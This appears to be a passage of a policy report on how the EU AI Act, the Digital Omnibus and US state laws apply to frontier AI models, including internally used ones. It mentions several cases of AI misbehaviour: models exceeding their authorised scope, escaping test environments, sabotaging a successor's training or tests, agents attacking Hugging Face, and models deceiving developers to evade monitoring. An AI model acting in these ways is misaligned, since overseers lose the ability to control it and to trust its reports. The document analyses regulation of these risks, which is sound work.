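| Anthropic's step in 2026 | Did it place Mythos Preview on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| April: preview for mainly American companies | Probably, if a partner's European staff could use it for their work; otherwise probably not |
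| June: extension to 150 more companies in 15 countries, subject to security requirements | Probably, if a company in an EU country received access |
| June: invitation to ENISA | Doubtful, since ENISA had no effective access by 1 July |
| June: public release of Fable 5 | Yes, if Fable 5 was available in the EU and the two are versions of one model |

ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports the June extension but does not list the countries. Multinational companies such as Amazon and Apple also have large European offices, so Mythos may have been on the EU market from April. Anthropic could settle the question with its access records.

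CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Glasswing partly fits that exemption, because it let organisations try the model before a wider release. But the partners were also using it to repair software that their customers depend on, and it is hard to call a company's ordinary business use of a model research on that model.

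The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if someone uses their output in the EU. CMS asks whether this would cover a model that its provider blocks in Europe but that somebody uses to hack European computers. The clause could also cover ordinary software. If an American company fixes a flaw that Mythos found, and millions of Europeans install the update, they are arguably using the model's output. A court would probably hesitate to apply the Act that broadly. Moreover, the clause concerns AI systems, whereas the safety duties at issue here apply to models.

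The main duties fell due when Mythos was placed on the market. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic therefore owed its risk assessment and Model Report in April or June, depending on which date counts as market placement. It should have notified the Commission earlier in either case, since it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all its customers and CMS sees little doubt that Mythos belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission could not enforce any of these duties before 2 August, and even after that date its orders would not have lifted a US export ban.

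### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved but still in training

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September 2026. If no outside customer had received the model, OpenAI had not placed it on the market by releasing it, but the Act might still cover it as a version of a model that OpenAI already sells.

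Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the main training run and includes any later training by the provider. The version number suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-6.1 Astra is GPT-6 Astra with further training. If so, it counts as the same model, which went on sale on 3 September, and OpenAI has to keep assessing its risks and protecting it from theft. If OpenAI trained it from scratch, it is a separate model that has never been on the market, and the Act covers it only if internal use counts as placing it on the market.

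Whether the two count as one model affects what the AI Office sees. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that developments have materially undermined its case for the model's safety. If the two are one model, the failed tests could provide those grounds, because they may reveal a tendency that the released version shares. If they are separate, the report on GPT-6.1 Astra isn't due until release, so the AI Office would have no right to a full report while the model is shelved, even though its developer considers it unsafe to sell.

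The Code also requires OpenAI to judge separately whether the risks of further training are acceptable, even after it decides not to sell the model. Customers can't misuse a model that stays inside the company, but the model can still escape its test environment or misuse the access staff have given it.

### The legal texts on internal use

A model that a company never intends to sell raises the hardest question, and the Act doesn't answer it clearly. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, it also covers putting them into service, which Article 3 defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, connects the two in four sentences that are hard to reconcile:

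- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".
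- The definition of a general-purpose model should leave out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

The Code is more specific about internal use. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must reassess a model during its life cycle, for example when it gains new tools or more computing power to run on. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how other AI systems will help develop the model over the next six months. A research model used only inside the company could therefore appear in the report on a product it helped build.

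That gives the AI Office some information about such a model but not an assessment of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the detailed reports depend on a company placing the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general Framework, and perhaps an incident report if something goes wrong.

### Two readings, tested on a model that is never sold

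Suppose a Californian laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and builds it into an agent that writes code and starts training runs. The laboratory never sells the agent and uses it only to help develop the next model.

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) gives the fullest argument that the Act could cover such a model, though he calls the question open. He argues that the agent is an AI system, that the company puts it into service when staff begin to use it, and that the model inside then counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. The first step fits the European Commission's view that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion as Pistillo. A model needs tools and connections to do useful work inside a company, so most internal models would be part of a system.

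Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model in the provider's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines give this some support by listing a model used for internal processes as an example of market placement. But the example presumably covers only the processes that Recital 97 doesn't exclude. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it would nearly erase the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

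Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The laboratory might claim this exemption by arguing that its agent only does research. Pistillo interprets the exemption narrowly by comparing it with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, a small model trained to show how deception arises would be scientific, while a model that makes training more efficient, as the Californian agent does, would be product-oriented.

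Pistillo's main argument depends on where the employees using the agent work. The definition requires own use "in the Union", so the agent clearly qualifies only if staff in Europe use it. He also considers a company that runs the agent abroad and sends its research results to staff in Europe, but that argument relies on the clause about output, which covers AI systems rather than models. A laboratory could avoid both arguments, without making the agent any safer, by blocking staff in Europe from using it and not sending them its results.

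The opposing reading is that internal use doesn't trigger the duties on models, because Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for systems. On this reading, legislators could have added models to that wording if they had wanted internal use to count. Barry Scannell, a lawyer, argued after the summer's incidents that the Act doesn't apply to development and testing, so he would presumably put the Californian agent outside it too.

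Supporters of coverage have to rely on Recital 97 to fill this gap, but under EU case law a recital can't override an article. Pistillo uses that rule against Recital 109, which could otherwise widen the research exemption, but the rule also limits his own use of Recital 97. A court could accept Recital 97 as an explanation of what "placing on the market" means, but not as a new trigger for duties.

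The sentence on purely internal processes also helps the laboratory. Today's customers would notice nothing if the agent stopped working tomorrow, so it is arguably not essential to any product. The Commission could answer that the next product depends on it. It could also cite the sentence directly after the exclusion, which covers systemic-risk models and gives their "potential significantly negative effects" as the reason. But the laboratory can reply that this sentence refers only to "relevant" obligations, and an obligation has to apply before it can be relevant.

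Legal scholars also disagree about how broad the research exemption is. Michèle Finck, who sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel, has compared it with EU data protection law, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes privately funded work. Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, whom Pistillo cites, doubt that it is easy to tell when research comes under the Act, because one project may have both scientific and practical uses. The limit on scale is also hard to defend, because some scientific research, such as that at the Large Hadron Collider, is very large.

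Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's simple internal tools but not its most capable model. This is less odd than it looks, since the Act imposes few duties on AI systems that have no sensitive use. Still, his reading that the Act covers internal models is reasonable for an agent that European staff use every day to build a commercial product, but the opposing reading is clearly stronger for an agent used only in California.

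### When models help to build their successors

This dispute matters because developers can use important models internally for months before releasing them. METR, cited by Pistillo, estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an internal model with a two-month lead can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as public models can. If AI-led research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lead would allow tasks twice as long, and a six-month lead would allow tasks eight times as long.

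Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or launch training runs. A model with that access could weaken the tests for its successor or introduce a flaw into its training, either by mistake or in pursuit of its own goal. The company might then release the successor and send the AI Office a Model Report without knowing about the flaw. An attacker who stole the internal model could also do harm with it immediately.

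Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI-led research grew quickly in 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error they share with the model that did it could distort the figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but writing code is only part of research.

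OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. By its definition, such a system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

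These figures do not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would finish in 74 per cent of the original time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the true figure, but people spend time supervising Claude, which would lower it.

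Public results don't show a doubling either. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024, and a doubling would have meant about 28. But the index doesn't measure what laboratories keep to themselves, and research that Claude led in August may not affect a released model until 2027.

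Tests on real research problems have also had mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that judgement was still a bottleneck in July.

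The AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of technological developments that it presented to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, according to Uuk, and the Scientific Panel had discussed recursive self-improvement in October. But the Office lacks a regular source of information. A company may fine-tune an internal model every day, and it decides for itself which changes are material. If a model's score rose by 1 per cent a day, no single day's increase would look important, but after 60 days the score would be 82 per cent higher.

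### How the EU could cover internal models

The Commission's quickest option is to revise its guidelines. It could state that a provider places a systemic-risk model on the market when European staff begin to use it in their daily work, and that developing the next commercial model counts as essential for providing a product. This would give companies a clear warning within months. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and they can't make use in California count as use in the Union.

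A revised Code could go further, because signatories can promise more than the Act requires. It could require a Model Report when a company starts relying on an internal model for research, with updates every three months. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper criticise that law for leaving "extensive" use undefined and for requiring summaries without the underlying evaluation data. The Code could base the reporting requirement on what the model is allowed to do, such as starting training runs without approval, and require the random test samples that Model Reports already contain. Companies could still refuse to sign, as Meta did.

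Only an amendment would bind every company that sells in Europe. MLex (2026) reported on 7 September that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act should cover risks from models still in testing. One option is to require any provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market to also assess and report on its more capable internal models. EU governments and Parliament would both have to agree, so a change is unlikely to apply before August 2027.

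Such an amendment would burden safety teams inside the large companies more than academics. These teams deliberately train deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and reporting each one would slow useful work. The amendment could exempt small experimental models in controlled conditions, much as Pistillo's reading of Article 2(6) already does. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* argues that academics lack the time, money and expertise to meet duties written for companies such as Google, but the compute threshold would spare nearly all of them.

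Jurisdiction is harder to solve. Slaughter and May (2026) describe the Act's effect outside the EU as broad, but an American company that trains and uses a model at home can fairly ask why the EU should supervise it. The EU's best answer is that supervision would be a condition of selling in Europe. Regulators in other fields already examine how a product was developed. Kwon and Casper note, for example, that American drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a medicine. Such a condition would not reach a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, or one whose government forbids it to share the model.

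Until the law changes, the Commission can ask about an internal model when it assesses a product that the model helped to build. For example, if GPT-6.1 Astra or a similar model wrote part of a future product's training code, the AI Office could request the records of that work. The Office would first have to know that the internal model exists, so the Code's questions about how a company develops its models are worth reading closely.

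## The 2026 amendments and the dispute over cost

The EU can amend the AI Act quickly. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, 250 days after the Commission proposed it. By then, European manufacturers, several governments and the American administration had all complained about the Act, so the Omnibus is a fair test of whether the frontier rules can withstand pressure. It left those rules almost unchanged, though most of the pressure in the final months was on other parts of the law.

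### Who wanted a delay, and who got one

American technology companies did most of the early lobbying against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The US government joined them, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in general, without making demands about any particular article.

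On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, 46 executives of European companies published a letter asking the Commission's president for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) lists Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral among the signatories, and Kroet adds Philips and Siemens. If they had got the pause, the duties on general-purpose models would have started in August 2027, and OpenAI would have had no duty under the Act to report the Hugging Face attack.

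The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports, although he left open a delay to the Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code six days later.

Less than five months after the refusal, the Commission itself proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The compliance website Agent Liability EU (2026) dates the proposal to 19 November 2025. The Commission proposed the delay because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). Several countries had also not yet set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

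Parliament and the member states' governments had broadly agreed on the new dates by March 2026, but a dispute about industrial products nearly stopped the amendments from passing. Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the Act and leave them to their own safety laws (Caroli, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, 2026). A coalition of governments led by Germany wanted much the same (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, 2026). Talks failed on 28 April. The deal reached on 7 May, after nine hours of overnight negotiation, exempted only machinery.

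Civil society groups opposed another change, which lets companies use more sensitive personal data to detect bias. The change passed because legislators of all parties accepted that correcting bias justified the extra use of data. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the law on 16 June. The governments adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect six days before the old deadline for high-risk systems.

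Critics disagree about how much the deal changed. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) describes it as a loosening of duties for industry, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only bought itself time. Both mainly discuss the product rules.

The frontier rules probably escaped delay because the official reasons for it didn't apply to them. The Commission supervises models itself, so the rules didn't depend on national authorities, and the Code filled in for the missing standards. The rules had also applied since August 2025, so a pause would have suspended duties that companies were already supposed to be meeting. The Commission's refusal in July 2025 to pause the model duties, which the executives had explicitly requested, is therefore better evidence of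 the rules' strength than the Omnibus is.

### What the Omnibus changed

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Under the machinery law, which must adopt matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
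| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Safety duties for systemic-risk models | In force since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on a further extension.

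The only amended paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models concerns codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the EU. It now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the recitals in the official text on EUR-Lex, codes don't need formal approval because they have limited legal effect. The change has little practical effect because the Commission had already accepted the Code of July 2025 as adequate.

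The larger change for frontier companies lies outside that chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the date given by Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first group has several exceptions:

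- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws;
- safety systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The Office has powers over the systems it supervises that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep documents and impose penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The articles on enforcing the duties for models contain no comparable right to enter a building.

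These inspections could help with frontier risk indirectly, because the Office may use what it collects in them for any purpose of the AI Act, which on its face includes a case about the model. If officials inspecting a chatbot's labelling found records of an unreported break-in, they could presumably act on them. They could not invent a labelling problem as a pretext for a search, since the recitals forbid the Office to get around the limits on its powers. The right of entry applies only within the EU, so officials could enter a company's Irish subsidiary but not the Californian laboratory where the company trains its models.

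The new role also gives the Office more work. Under the Omnibus, the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so no posts are guaranteed. The Office can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules on systems, but only after it has won a case. In the meantime, staff who read Model Reports may have to compete for money and attention with colleagues who handle complaints about chatbots.

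### An agent that runs part of a power grid

A company might train a systemic-risk model, build it into an agent that balances supply and demand on electricity networks, and start selling the agent to European grid operators in January 2027.

The duties on the model already apply in full. The company must have notified the Commission, assessed risks such as cyberattack and loss of control, protected the weights and delivered its Model Report. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that, under the Code, the company's evaluations should also reveal what the model can do as part of a larger system. If the agent caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid, the company would have to report it to the AI Office within two days, and the Commission could fine it for failing to do so.

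The duties for high-risk systems will apply to the agent later, if at all. Only "safety components" of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, and the Omnibus narrowed that term. A system used solely to improve performance or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The company might describe its agent as an efficiency tool, which would be hard to defend if the agent could cut power to a hospital, but easier if it only forecast demand.

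If the agent is high-risk, the company must manage its risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust, but only from 2 December 2027. For the agent's first 11 months on the market, these rules therefore don't require anyone to check whether an operator can overrule it in an emergency. The model evaluations test whether the model could cause large-scale harm in general, so a model can pass them and still be badly connected to a particular substation. Separate EU rules on the security of energy networks apply throughout, but legislators did not write them with autonomous agents in mind.

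The gap could outlast December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of that design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private grid operator could therefore run the agent for years without the high-risk duties applying. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the company has a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one is safer. The Commission could remove that incentive by stating in guidance that security fixes don't end the exemption.

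Supervision is divided as well. Because critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions, a national authority supervises the agent while the Commission supervises the model, even if one company made both. After a blackout, the Commission would hold the Model Report and the national authority would hold the agent's records, so neither would start with all the relevant information, though they can share it.

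If a different company had built the agent, the model's developer would have to agree in writing with that company on what information and technical access to provide. A developer that breached this duty could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The duty is one of the high-risk rules, so it too will not apply until December 2027.

### The case that the rules cost too much

The executives who signed the 2025 letter argued that complex rules endanger both Europe's AI developers and the ability of its other industries to use AI at the scale that global competition requires. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the estimates usually used to support such claims: up to €400,000 to bring a system or model into compliance, and up to 17 per cent on top of development costs. Both figures are upper limits for the product rules and date from the debate over the Commission's 2021 proposal,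 which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the frontier duties.

Late launches are better documented. The best-known cases involve other laws:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
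| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | Chiefly privacy law |

Ireland's data protection regulator held up Bard and questioned Meta's plan to train on its users' posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms, while Meta more vaguely cited an unpredictable regulatory environment. The delays lasted four to eighteen months and were a loss to European users and businesses, but all four products launched before the frontier duties began to apply in August 2025. The most prominent later case, Claude Mythos Preview, doesn't support the complaint either, because Anthropic's own caution and an American export ban limited access to it.

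The absence of documented cases so far is only weak reassurance, because the Commission has been able to punish breaches only since August 2026 and a company that quietly withholds a model from Europe does not have to explain why. A better test will come when the Commission first orders a provider to do something expensive.

European developers' more specific complaint is that an American company can launch at home, earn money there and enter Europe once its paperwork is ready, while a French company that launches at home must meet all its duties from the first day. American competitors take on the same duties as soon as they sell in Europe, so the disadvantage is one of timing and size. Mistral seems to have found this disadvantage bearable, since it signed both the Code and the letter asking for a pause.

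### How large the bill is

Defenders reply that the rules cover few companies and cost little compared with training the models. The first claim is right. The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies, and most firms that use AI in Europe will never train a systemic-risk model.

The second half depends on the size of the model. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Training a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, or €14 million if a chip costs €2 an hour to rent.

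If compliance takes a team of 20 people at €200,000 each, staff would cost €4 million a year. Outside tests of all four compulsory risks would add €480,000 if each test takes three specialists 20 business days at €2,000 a day each. The total would be about €4.5 million.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the training run | Compliance bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (the threshold) | €14 million | 32% |
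| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | €53 million | 8.5% |
| 10²⁶ | €139 million | 3.2% |
| 10²⁷ | €1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The shares are too high in one respect, because the final training run is only part of a model's cost. Salaries, data and failed experiments can easily cost more. Leading laboratories also did much of this safety work before the Act, so the Act adds less to their costs than the full amount. However, a company with several frontier models would need far more than 20 people.

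Even if the estimates are well off, the cost is trivial for the largest developers and serious for a company that has only just crossed the threshold. The smaller company is more likely to be European, which explains why France and Germany wanted a higher threshold. The Code's exemptions for models no more dangerous than earlier ones give it some relief, but the Omnibus gives it none. The Omnibus capped medium-sized companies' fines under the product rules at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, but the cap for model providers is still the higher of the two.

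For the largest developers, delays cost more than staff. If four weeks of outside testing delayed a model that earns €1 billion a year, the company would forgo about €77 million, 17 times the compliance bill above. It could avoid most of that loss by letting evaluators start before training ends, and some customers would buy later. But the company would still have a strong reason to give evaluators four days instead of four weeks, whatever it spends on compliance.

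The evidence that the frontier rules cost Europe too much is weak. The case against the product rules is stronger, and legislators partly conceded it in the Omnibus, which justifies delaying those rules by the risk of a significant increase in implementation costs. Privacy and competition law account for the delayed product launches in Europe, so weakening the duties on frontier models would do very little to bring those products sooner.

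### How the frontier rules can still change

The Commission can change some of the rules by delegated act, including the compute threshold, the criteria for designating models and the list of what providers must document. Parliament and the governments have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Either can also withdraw the power. The power lasts until the summer of 2029 and then renews automatically for five years unless one of them opposes the renewal.

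The Commission can't change the safety duties in Article 55 this way. It can require evaluations of more models, but it can't set a standard for "adequate" cybersecurity or add near misses to the incidents that companies must report.

Article 56, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the amendments marked, also lets the Commission set common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider, including non-signatories such as Meta. The Commission is unlikely to use this power soon, since it would have to declare the Code it endorsed in 2025 inadequate. Still, the possibility gives companies a reason to accept a stricter Code when the AI Office proposes one.

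A harmonised standard for general-purpose models is further off. Marcelin notes that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the first appeared 41 months later. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would produce its first standard in June 2030.

The Act also requires periodic reviews, which the Omnibus left in place. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years thereafter, it must report on the Act as a whole and propose amendments where necessary. This schedule suits product law but is very slow for frontier models, since a four-year cycle could span several generations of them.

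A further amendment could come much sooner, and it could either strengthen or weaken the Act. Parliament and the governments added the ban on sexual deepfakes to the Commission's proposal after xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images on a huge scale in the winter of 2025–26, and the ban became law within months. Legislators alarmed by the laboratory break-ins could likewise add cyberattacks to the definition of a serious incident. But any proposal that reopens the Act also gives its opponents another chance to weaken Article 55, and critics such as Raposo, who think the Omnibus fixed too little, are already arguing for reopening it.

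## Whether other countries and companies follow the European rules

EU law often changes products and statutes outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". In its de facto form, a company that must meet an EU rule in Europe applies it everywhere, because one standard costs less than two. In its de jure form, another country copies the rule into its own law. Both forms matter for frontier AI risk, because American and Chinese companies build the most capable models and the Commission can do little about a model that nobody offers in the EU.

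### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, built on Bradford's work to forecast how far the AI Act, then still a proposal, would spread. They expected companies to apply an EU rule worldwide more readily under five conditions:

- **Market size.** The EU market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- **Stringency.** The EU rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
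- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU can write workable rules and enforce them.
- **Inelastic demand.** Customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- **Costly differentiation.** Making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is expensive.

The duties on frontier models meet most of these conditions. Europe is a large market, the Act is stricter than American law on several points, and complying costs the biggest developers little compared with training. Regulatory capacity is the condition they meet least well, because the AI Office has few staff.

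Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly in high-risk products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it might extend to foundation models too. They considered China more likely than the United States to copy the law, because China had often borrowed from EU legislation before. They wrote before ChatGPT was released and before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. Their main prediction can't be tested yet because the high-risk duties won't apply until December 2027, but responses to the frontier rules can be used to test their reasoning.

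Their fifth condition applies differently to different duties. If a developer tests whether its model can plan a cyberattack, the result holds wherever people use the model. A company also can't protect the model's weights only for Europe when the file is stored in California. It could train a more cautious version for Europe, but it would then have to test and maintain two models. Filters on requests are much easier to vary by region. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute a version of Astra without its cyber classifiers, so it could presumably also switch them off for a region.

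Launch dates are even easier to vary by region. If a model earns €1 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, a four-week delay there costs about €15 million, compared with €77 million for a worldwide delay. The company therefore saves €62 million by launching elsewhere first, and the block on European users costs almost nothing to implement. The rules' de facto effect outside the EU should therefore be strongest on what developers learn about their models and how they guard them, and weakest on when they release them.

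### What the developers' documents show

The best evidence that the European rules have a de facto effect outside Europe is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both the Code of Practice and Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation, a European category of risk that the American state laws leave out of their definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI uses the same document in the United States. But the framework sets no risk tiers for manipulation, so the category has not visibly changed any decision about a model.

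Anthropic's documents, by contrast, suggest that its European commitment did not set its worldwide standard. The company had already signed the Code when it dropped the pledge to pause from its company-wide policy in February 2026. It would have had little reason to loosen that policy if it were applying the European commitment worldwide. Its promise to the AI Office is now stricter than its public policy.

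Meta refused to sign the Code, which is voluntary, though it has published its own framework. If it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Californian law requires it to publish and follow such a framework anyway.

None of these documents identifies a safeguard that a company adopted for Europe and then extended to the rest of the world, and the convergence visible so far is in paperwork. Such safeguards may still exist, since companies seldom explain why they add them.

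A single framework used in both places can still have legal effects that neither regulator planned. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer adds a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks to a shared framework to satisfy the AI Office, Illinois's attorney general could penalise it for ignoring that safeguard, even though no American legislator had copied the European commitment into law.

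### Four sets of rules compared

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act in December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of models on the EU market above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
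| Evaluation or audit | Act requires evaluation; Code adds external evaluators, with exceptions | Developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk; no outside audit | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| First incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
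| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

The starting dates come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) also gives January 2028 as the starting date for Illinois's incident reports, but the Illinois Act's section on those reports contains no such delay.

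The EU rules cover more models than the American state laws do. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold and well below the American one. The EU's penalties are also much larger. A state fine of $3 million equals about four minutes of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, while the maximum European fine would equal about eleven days of it. The state laws require a company to publish how it decides whether to release a model, but unlike the Code, they don't require it to find the risks acceptable first.

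The American laws are stronger than the AI Act on models that a company never sells, which the Act may not cover. In Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. Its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight, and it must normally send the state a summary of those risks every three months. A laboratory that used an agent only to build its successor would therefore find it much harder to avoid the American laws than the AI Act.

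Illinois also requires developers to report some near misses that fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in Illinois require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but the fourth requires no harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and companies will probably dispute how far this exemption goes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to make them break out of their environment.

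The differences mean that companies have to file several reports on one event. If all four sets of rules had applied to a cybersecurity breach that a developer discovered on 20 July 2026, its first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. A company could meet all four deadlines by reporting to everyone within 72 hours. That would also be a de facto effect, with the New York and Illinois deadlines determining when the company reports to Brussels.

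### Where the American rules came from

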